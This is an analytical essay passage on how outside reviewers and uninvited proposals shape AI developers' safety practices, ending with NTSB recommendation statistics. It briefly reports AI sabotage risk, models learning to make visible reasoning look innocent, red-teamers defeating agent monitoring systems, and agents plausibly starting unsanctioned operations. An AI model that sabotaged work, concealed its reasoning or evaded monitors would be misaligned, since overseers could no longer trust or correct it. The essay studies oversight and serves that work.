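One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model attempt each task several times in all its tests and keep the best attempt. OpenAI had done this in its hacking tests and expected to gain little from repeating the other tests this way. Another recommendation was to estimate how well a model would perform if it could fill in answers that a closed model refused to give. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless substitute questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about dangerous questions.

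The remaining recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for a High rating, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test provided a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. An outsider might be suspicious of this apparently cautious answer, because ProtocolQA was the one biology test o3 had not passed, and keeping it as a requirement could make it easier for a model to stay below High. In OpenAI's favour, it had also built a new test of the same skill from unpublished laboratory procedures, and every model it tested fell short of the expert threshold there as well. Outsiders can't easily tell whether ProtocolQA made any difference without knowing how OpenAI combines its tests, but they can debate the decision because OpenAI published the recommendation and its answer.

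SecureBio also tested the model directly. It found that the version trained for misuse generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. This suggested that releasing gpt-oss could make dangerous biological abilities more widely available, which was the risk OpenAI was trying to assess. OpenAI then ran its own tests and found that two open models released since SecureBio's work, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were about as capable. If so, withholding gpt-oss would have achieved less than SecureBio's result suggested. But OpenAI made the final judgment, and the open models it used for comparison had become stronger while the review was under way.

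### Reviewing Anthropic's argument

In August 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review whether the evidence in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) supported its conclusion. The conclusion was that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful acts that a model takes without anyone asking it to, such as corrupting safety research or hiding a weakness in code.

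METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes much deeper access than METR had at OpenAI. Anthropic shared the full text alongside the version it planned to publish, a draft critique by an internal team, and samples of data from earlier tests. METR also asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed and invited volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview when it finished the review. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist, which is only slightly reassuring.

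The checklist was more useful for an answer that turned out to be doubtful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. METR's request for details led Anthropic to investigate further. It found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

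METR's earlier draft listed 23 problems with Anthropic's argument, six of them significant. Its final review listed 12, including some new ones, and three of the 12 were significant. METR agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages the company had removed from the published report. METR considered how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the removals reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about how much more capable its newer models were than older ones. Anthropic added some details. Readers still couldn't see the removed passages, but METR had read them and told readers that little of importance was missing.

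### What a revised report conceals

A reviewer can look unnecessary when the developer takes their advice. If the developer fixes every problem before publication and the reviewer publishes only a review of the corrected text, readers will see a sound report and a reviewer with few complaints.

METR avoided this when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. Anthropic sent the report on 11 February, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor problems from its review. It then published both versions of the review and recommended that readers use the original because it assessed the report as METR first received it.

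METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also recommended changes that went beyond editing the report. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR thought Anthropic should get closer to 100%. METR also wanted stronger tests of what the model could do unaided, because Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The same survey was a bigger problem in another review that spring, of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50%". An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand would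 have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR asked Anthropic to correct the claim and expected it to do so. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

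METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because METR had run its own tests on the model and the public had used it for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. That evidence became available after the release. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

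### From checking an argument to making an assessment

A reviewer who checks a developer's argument starts with the question the developer chose and mostly uses evidence the developer collected. This can catch a weak survey or an overconfident sentence, but it is unlikely to reveal a danger that nobody at the company has thought of. In an independent assessment, the reviewer decides what evidence is needed and draws their own conclusion, which may not match anything the company has written.

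METR did both at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The reviewers interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, computing and the performance of unreleased models, but they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems. Their rough estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

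METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written on the same subject. In its public report in August, Anthropic had described AI's effect as a considerable speed-up, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "About two" would have told the public more than "less than two", and readers without access to the private version could not have known that the company had doubts.

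In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement seems more useful than one about the level of risk, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

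### Finding flaws that developers can repair

Some invited reviewers attack a system instead of assessing an argument about it. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In the other, held in the autumn, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's system. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities.

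The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for governments. Brundage and colleagues reported that the institutes have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. OpenAI names both institutes as partners, separately from the private assessors whose contract terms it describes.

The developer can rerun the same attack after a fix, so there is much less room to disagree about whether it has adopted the advice than there was over OpenAI's criteria for a High rating. These fixes are good evidence that invited testing can make a model safer, but weaker evidence that a developer would delay a profitable release if advised to.

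### The terms of a review

Money is the most obvious way for a developer to influence a reviewer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. But a reviewer may still want to be invited to the next review. METR accepts no payment for its assessments and refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though it makes considerable free use of their models. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it depends on the companies mainly for access.

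Confidentiality can limit reviewers more than money does. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the assessor's own work for the company and the terms of the agreement are both confidential, so an assessor who found the terms too restrictive would need permission to disclose them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing some of those terms. Reviewers also have to keep some information from their own colleagues. METR sorts what it knows into six levels, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved discuss an unreleased model, using a codename.

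The developer's control over what a reviewer publishes has changed quickly:

| METR's work | What the developer could do before publication | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | Withhold approval | Had METR remove one reference |
| Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text for confidential information | Made no changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact or veto | Led METR to reword one minor point |
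| Anthropic's research automation report, May 2026 | Redact or veto | Made no redactions |
| Four-company assessment, 2026 | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not veto the public report | Removed some supporting details |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact, with METR free to disclose that it had | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

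METR removed one reference from its account of the gpt-oss review. The reference, in the passage about the unpublished criteria, compared OpenAI's early draft with the published paper, and OpenAI said the contents of drafts were confidential. METR kept its conclusion, but readers lost some of the evidence for the point the two organisations disagreed on most.

Developers have since given up some of their power to block publication, but the largest redactions came in the last and most thorough assessment. That makes sense, because a reviewer who has spent 11 weeks with internal data can reveal much more confidential information than one who has seen only a draft and some transcripts.

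The time allowed affects what reviewers can recommend as well as how carefully they can look. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days applied to carrying out the advice, so it ruled out proposals that would take longer. For Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR had longer to ask questions, but the models were already in public use. Its advice could improve the next assessment or lead to better monitoring, but it could not delay the release.

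Finally, the developer usually chooses its reviewer. But at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its public purpose, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report and said it should next time. A reviewer chosen by the trustees would have less reason to please the managers whose work it was judging.

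### The charge of lent credibility

Critics can reasonably object that these reviewers give a company credibility without gaining any power over it. OpenAI says that one purpose of inviting outside testers is to build trust in its evaluations. A customer who reads that METR reviewed the gpt-oss tests may assume that METR thought the model was safe to release, although OpenAI had not asked METR to judge that. If a reviewer objects, the company can still proceed as planned.

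METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the critics unusually good evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models to see whether AI agents could start running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to shut down. It also explained how its need for good relations with the companies had affected the project. Any company could leave without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. METR was reluctant to challenge redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

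One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right about bargaining power. METR has enough money to do without any one company's payments, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

Invited reviewers seem to do more than endorse decisions the company has already made. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review in May 2026, but METR still published its finding that the company's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic also revised its claims when METR questioned them, and OpenAI added tests and training data. These changes mostly affected how the companies measured and described risk. None stopped a release, although better measurements might lead to a different decision next time.

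Defenders of invited review can also argue that a reviewer doesn't need power if the developer has to refuse in public. When OpenAI explained why it kept ProtocolQA, any biologist or rival evaluator could dispute the explanation. A company that refuses a sensible recommendation for a bad reason may then damage its reputation, even if the reviewer threatens nothing.

This works only if the company publishes all its significant refusals in enough detail for others to assess them. OpenAI published reasons for three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on. By the count above, the other eight were probably all among METR's less urgent ones, and METR says OpenAI told it why it had refused them. If so, OpenAI could have published those reasons too with little extra work.

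## How uninvited proposals reach developers

An uninvited outsider has no draft to comment on, no meeting with the researchers and no assurance of a reply. The first people to consider advising AGI projects uninvited were mostly pessimistic about it.

### A warning pack for AI makers

In January 2010, a friend of Stuart Armstrong's who was about to start programming an AI asked him how to make it safer. In *Advice for AI makers*, Armstrong (2010) passed the question on to LessWrong readers. He hoped their answers might become a "warning pack" for other AI makers, who had not asked for one. He thought "don't do it" was good advice but expected his friend to ignore it, so he also wanted ways to reduce the project's risk.

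The replies were an odd mix. Yudkowsky wrote that making AI safe would take a group of geniuses a decade or two, and that anyone looking for a quick fix was "out of luck". Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the forum, advised people building useful tools to learn statistics and machine learning first, and people interested in self-improving AI to put programming aside and study fundamental mathematics. Wei Dai doubted that tools and self-improving AI could be kept separate, because any AI might notice that it could build a better AI to do its job. Other commenters suggested proving simple properties of the code with theorem-proving software, or keeping the computer away from robotic arms and radio transmitters. One proposed connecting the program to a device that could kill the programmer, reasoning that if every test terrified him, everyone else would probably be safe.

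Dai also asked how the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, could persuade anyone to give up building AGI when its own research director, Ben Goertzel, was helping a friend build one at a Chinese university with government money. Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel each considered the other "mostly harmless". Armstrong's friend had similarly defended himself by saying that he was unlikely to make much difference to the field and so wouldn't create much risk. A developer who believes this has little reason to adopt a burdensome safeguard, and he may have a nearly finished system by the time he changes his mind.

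### Can safety arrive late?

MIRI discussed that problem in October 2013 with three people who doubted its strategy: Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford. In the transcript published by MIRI (2014), Karnofsky asked whether the institute should try to build a safe AI itself or produce research for others to use. Yudkowsky said he had "never held out much hope" of approaching an AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing it results that would make its AI safe. In his view, the project would have needed to take safety seriously from the beginning. He thought a safe design might reuse parts of an existing system, such as a well-understood vision program, but he was much more pessimistic about fitting a safe design on top of an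 existing system.

Steinhardt wasn't convinced that developers had to build safety in from the start. He thought that the more technical work people do on a safeguard, the later in a project developers can add it. A safeguard for the start of a project needs the least technical work but much more outreach, because its supporters must persuade developers to change how they begin. Amodei asked at what level of a system its overall goals started to matter. Engineers were already building perception software without thinking about safety, and he doubted that an AI containing it would necessarily be dangerous.

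They also disagreed about how finished a proposal had to be. According to a summary that all the participants approved before MIRI (2014) published it, Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics needed only a plain-English description of a safety problem, since they are trained to make such problems precise. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before handing it to anyone else.

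Developers have since added many safeguards late, including limits on use and monitoring systems, which supports Steinhardt's view. But Yudkowsky was worried about an AI far more intelligent than people that could rewrite itself, and nobody has tested a late safeguard on such a system. Yudkowsky's view of how finished a proposal should be has held up better. The most widely copied outside proposal came with sample wording that a company could adapt. Karnofsky helped to phrase it, and Amodei's company was the first to adopt it.

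### A policy design

In September 2023 METR was still called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer publish a policy stating how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. METR wanted a policy to have five components:

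- limits, meaning the test results that would show further scaling to be unsafe
- the protections needed to contain the risks
- a procedure for evaluating models in time to catch early warnings
- a planned response, including a pause, if a model passed the limits before the protections were ready
- accountability, so that outsiders could check and criticise what the developer did

METR gave biological weapons as an example. If a model could help someone make one, its developer would need to prevent users from getting that help or let no one use the model, including its own staff. The developer would also need to protect the weights from theft. If it couldn't, it should secure them as well as possible and train no more models with that ability until its security improved.

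This design let people agree on when development should halt without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Someone who wanted a moratorium could support it because dangerous test results would halt development, as could someone who thought it was too early to worry, since development would otherwise continue. METR also allowed that a developer facing careless rivals might in some cases continue past its limits if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

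The proposal reached Anthropic, the first company to adopt it, through private conversations rather than METR's web page, which was published on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. Anthropic described its commitments as in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* credits ARC with the original suggestion. Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to a list quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. So ARC may have thought of the policy without being asked, but by the time Anthropic adopted it, the two were working together and Anthropic already knew Christiano.

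Anthropic adopted more than the general idea. It sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold at 50% overall success on a list of tasks it had developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, who specialised in this risk.

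The policy required little of Anthropic at first. The company put its existing model, Claude 2, at the second level, and it had already promised many of the measures for that level. The hard commitments applied to future models. Anthropic expected those commitments to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, so they were much easier to accept in 2023 than they would have been once they took effect.

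Other developers adopted the idea, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* notes that the British government had taken it up under that name. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the twenty had published a policy by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other eight, according to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing similar.

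METR also counted what the twelve policies contained. Its categories in 2025 were not quite those of 2023, but they roughly correspond:

| METR's 2023 component | Nearest elements in the 2025 count | Policies with each, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 |
| | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Evaluation | A timetable for tests | 9 |
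| | Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Oversight of the policy | 12 |
| | A process for updating it | 12 |

Every company adopted some form of oversight, though METR counted stated intentions, which are easy to make. Full testing was the least common element. Four companies, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, gave no conditions for halting development, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months after the count. The companies therefore copied the parts that describe good management more readily than the parts that could stop a project. But these differences come from only a few policies, and some of the companies with gaps, such as Cohere and Naver, were not building the most advanced models.

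Self-copying, ARC's speciality, also became less prominent in developers' policies. By December 2025, METR listed it among the abilities that only some policies covered, and METR's summary of the main threats in Anthropic's policy no longer included it. Automated AI research had become a more common concern.

The clearest credit to METR came in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company complied with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says that its approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR", as well as on industry best practices. California now requires large developers to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it, so the law imposes, at least in outline, what METR suggested in 2023. METR had hoped for something like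 this. It had presented the policies as a way to practise for regulation, and a month after publishing the proposal it reworded the page because some readers feared it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation.

OpenAI's framework doesn't make it much easier for the next outside group like METR to propose safeguards. The framework lists the people who may propose changes to it, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel, and all of them work for OpenAI. The company "may solicit" advice from outside experts. An uninvited proposal could still reach OpenAI through the yearly review, when its lawyers may consider new safeguards and industry standards, but the proposal's author would first need to get the idea noticed somewhere else.

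### A security standard

RAND, an American research organisation, instead gave developers a scale for measuring their own security. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to steal or misuse a model's weights, estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the most capable states, and described five levels of security.

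A company can easily adopt a scale like this in part, by accepting RAND's way of describing security and then choosing a low level. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, has recommended RAND levels for particular dangerous abilities, but not the highest, Level 5. Nobody has reached that level, which would withstand attacks by the best-equipped states.

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force is trying to close that gap. It has about fifty participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. One group of senior people looks for obstacles, while engineers and researchers work on prototypes and a draft standard. The stated aim is for American companies to be able to "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do ...".

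This plan applies Steinhardt's sliding scale. Securing a model against a hostile state normally has to begin long before the model exists, because the work involves buildings, chips and suppliers. If outsiders do enough of that work in advance, a developer can decide later. The plan leaves the decision entirely with the company, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. A company could send engineers to the working groups for years and never activate anything. Time may also run out. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches Level 5.

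### Reporting flaws without losing an account

Unlike people who report flaws in curl, someone who finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon may have had to break the company's terms of use to find it. The company's systems can't easily distinguish him from a criminal who typed the same things, and may close his account before he finishes the report.

In March 2024 a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. Both protections matter because a researcher who tests a public model and has a university lawyer may fear losing access more than a lawsuit, while an independent tester may fear the lawsuit more. Criminals might claim to be researchers, but a company could address this by asking testers to register beforehand, or by letting an independent body hear appeals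 from people whose accounts it has closed.

In 2025 researchers, some of whom had worked on the letter, proposed a fuller system. It included a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that covered more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer affected. The centre would help because a trick that gets past one company's model often works on another's. Without it, a tester has to find the right contact at each company, and the companies the tester doesn't know about stay exposed.

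The idea of a safe harbour also reached a government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor had requested, recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. A proposal that companies are free to ignore can therefore become an invited one if it goes to a government that has asked for advice, though legislators may then make it mandatory.

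Companies have been more willing to accept reports from outsiders than to give up the right to close their accounts. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave users an email address for reporting dangerous outputs, and promised a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and a maximum response time for successful attacks once its models reached ASL-3. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered selected testers up to $25,000 for a single method that defeated a model's defences against biological misuse. Testers selected by a company are not quite the uninvited testers on whose behalf the letter's signatories were asking. OpenAI's 2026 framework mentions vulnerability disclosure programmes and external forms for reporting safety incidents, but makes no promise about the accounts of people who test without permission, who have to check each programme's terms for one.

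### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published an AI Safety Index since December 2024. Outside experts grade the main developers on their safety practices, using published evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. If a company declines to answer, the experts grade it on the published evidence alone.

The questionnaire may be a better way to suggest a safeguard than the grades, though the grades get more attention. If the questionnaire asks whether employees can report safety concerns to someone outside their own management, somebody at the company has to find out. When the answer is no, that person has a specific gap to describe to a manager and a reason to raise it before the next edition. A letter recommending the same safeguard might never reach anyone who has to reply.

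It is much harder to show that a grade changed anything. The experts gave Meta an F in the index's first edition, and Meta published its first safety framework two months later, in February 2025. But Meta had already promised in Seoul to publish one by the next summit, which took place in Paris that same month. The F may have slightly improved the framework or added a little pressure to finish it.

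A more convincing case would be a company that adopted a practice soon after it appeared in the questionnaire, without pressure from a law, summit or rival to do so. An account from inside the company would strengthen the evidence. Even then, the index might have affected only the timing, because employees sometimes use an outside grade to win an argument they have been having for months.

### Advice for a project that does not exist

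Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that outsiders would arrive too late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) avoided this problem by addressing a project that nobody has started. Hastings-Woodhouse considered what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, which had become a less remote possibility in 2024, when a commission advising Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. She took no position on whether the government should do it.

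Her seven safety features are mostly institutions:

- rules for passing warnings up to the project's leaders
- protocols for pausing
- a board whose decisions bind the project
- internal audit and a separate team to monitor risk
- a division for dealing with foreign powers
- work on ways to verify international agreements
- limits on how far AI may automate the research

The proposals are specific enough for an official to use. For example, technical staff would report every quarter, and also whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or the model showed an ability on an agreed list. The project would set the level for reporting an ability well below the level for a pause, to give its leaders time to think. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and somebody would have to resolve the disagreement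 rather than just file it.

For urgent warnings she borrowed from CRITIC, a system that the American government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC reduced the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The precedent helps because the government has already solved a version of the problem, so an official reading the proposal doesn't have to believe an outsider's theory of how governments handle bad news.

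She also drew on the companies' frameworks. In the versions she used, OpenAI was to retest a model each time its effective computing doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Effective computing includes improvements in method as well as hardware. METR's proposal influenced these frameworks, so an idea from outsiders reached advice for a possible government project through the companies.

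Because the report was written so early, there is no safety team to read it and no manager who can say what the project has already considered. Some of the features also need Congress to give the board legal authority. For now the audience is a few officials and policy researchers who might be consulted if such a project began, and the proposal will help only if one of them remembers it. On Steinhardt's scale, she avoided the technical work of fixing a finished system but took on the work of outreach.

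### Influence or coincidence

When a company adopts a safeguard that an outsider proposed, the outsider may have had nothing to do with it. Adoption is stronger evidence of influence when it would have been unlikely otherwise. In an invented example, a company has a 90% probability of adopting a common safeguard if the proposal influenced it and 80% if it didn't. Someone who initially thought influence was as likely as not should, after the adoption, put its probability at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the company instead adopts an unusual detail from the proposal, with a probability of 30% under influence and only 2% otherwise, the same calculation gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02), or about 94%.

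Testing for dangerous abilities is a common safeguard in this sense. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* drew its fifty practices partly from what companies were already doing or planning in early 2023, which included such tests. A company that introduced them later could have got the idea almost anywhere. OpenAI now runs its models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections, which is close to what one of Armstrong's commenters recommended in 2010. The resemblance is no reason to credit the commenter, because security engineers routinely isolate untrusted software.

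Anthropic's test for self-copying is an unusual detail, because few people were working on that risk in 2023. ARC Evals was one of the groups that did, and Anthropic says it consulted them. The timing also fits, since according to the survey, ARC was developing a standard for testing dangerous abilities, aimed at leading AI companies, by May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy appeared. RAND's claim is weaker. Anthropic's first policy already graded its security by the kind of thief it should keep out, while RAND's full report came out in May 2024. RAND may have supplied a more exact scale for an idea that companies already had.

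An acknowledgement from the company is probably the best single piece of evidence that an outsider influenced its policy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged METR. Companies can give too much credit, particularly to an organisation whose good opinion they value. But they have an equally strong reason to present a good policy as their own, and OpenAI had no obvious need to mention METR in a document for regulators.

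The small number of people involved makes it harder to tell who influenced whom. Besides Christiano, Anthropic's first trustees included Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive. Karnofsky, who helped METR with its wording, had been arguing about AI strategy with Amodei since at least 2013. When friends discuss an idea for long enough, it doesn't have a single proposer, and an adviser can honestly believe he persuaded someone who already half agreed.

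Those connections are also the most uncomfortable thing the successful proposals have in common. METR and the Security Level 5 Task Force both had access to people who could approve their proposals. They also did much of the company's work for it, METR with sample wording and the Task Force with prototypes. Both let developers choose how far to go and left most of the burden for later. An outsider can imitate everything except the access. The nearest substitute may be to take a proposal to an organisation that has it. METR's *Published company policies* offers example drafts and other help to companies that are writing frameworks, so an improvement to one of those drafts might reach several developers even if the outsider knows nobody at any of them.

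The known cases can't show how well uninvited proposals work on average, because companies sometimes credit the person who suggested an idea they adopted but don't list the proposals they never answered.

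## How often recommendations without force are followed

Some public bodies that investigate accidents or inspect dangerous sites keep a list of everything they recommend, including what nobody adopted. They can't order anyone to follow their advice, so their records give a rough idea of how often organisations adopt expert safeguards they are free to refuse, but the headline figures are easy to misread.

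### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes to whoever could make them, which in aviation is usually the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator within the transport department. The NTSB has made over 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It can't enforce any of them, and tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment".

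The transport secretary, however, has a legal duty to answer. The U.S. Code gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The secretary must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The board then publishes both the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. The secretary must also send Congress a yearly report on recommendations about airlines, listing recent refusals and explaining any missed deadlines.

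That law doesn't cover manufacturers, but some of them follow recommendations anyway. In 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard, because a small lock ring was missing from its tail controls. The board asked the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, to make the ring a single-use part, warn operators about unapproved seals and rewrite the assembly instructions, and the company did all three. The requests were specific and inexpensive, and the investigators could point to the part that had failed.

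The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. These figures are almost certainly running totals, since separate yearly rates would probably vary more. In 2003 the NTSB announced a success rate of almost 82% since its founding, which matches the 81.9% listed for that year. A running total over several decades would barely change even if agencies had recently become much less cooperative.

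The acceptance rate also includes promised work, and readers can reconstruct it from the NTSB's January 2009 breakdown by agency. The board counted a recommendation as accepted if the recipient had finished the work or had plans that satisfied the board. It left out recommendations that it had reconsidered or replaced, that no longer applied, or for which it had not yet received and assessed a reply. By this method, the agency that regulates trucks and buses had an acceptance rate of 73%, though it had satisfactorily completed only 25 of its 70 recommendations, or 36%.

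More recent data has the same problem. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed up all 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025 recipients had completed 80 to the board's satisfaction, and the board had closed 29 as unacceptable. Another 69 were still open, 55 of them with replies the board found acceptable. (The other nine no longer applied, or the board had changed its mind.) Someone could report the result in at least three ways:

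| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, out of all issued | 80 / 187 | 43% |
| Completed, out of those closed as acceptable or unacceptable | 80 / 109 | 73% |
| Completed or acceptably promised, out of those the board had judged either way | 135 / 178 | 76% |

The 43% figure is a little pessimistic, because some of the open recommendations will eventually succeed. But it is the right figure for an outsider who wants to know whether a safeguard was in place five years later.

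Even successful recommendations can take a long time to carry out. The closed ones in Roggow's study took an average of 1,381 days, or nearly four years. At that speed, an AI safeguard proposed when Anthropic published its first safety framework, in September 2023, would be in place in the summer of 2027. Recipients can move much faster when they want to. In 2018 the board made an urgent recommendation against open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people couldn't quickly release, and the FAA prohibited such flights three days later.

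In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The acceptable share was 90%, but that figure excludes recommendations that were refused and not yet closed, which can stay open for years. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with replies the board considered unacceptable, including 60 to the FAA.

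### A warning from 2008

One of the FAA's refusals concerned a technology called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, while ADS-B In receives those broadcasts from other aircraft and can warn pilots about nearby traffic. The FAA made ADS-B Out compulsory in much of the country's airspace. In 2008 the board urged it to introduce ADS-B In as well, but it didn't.

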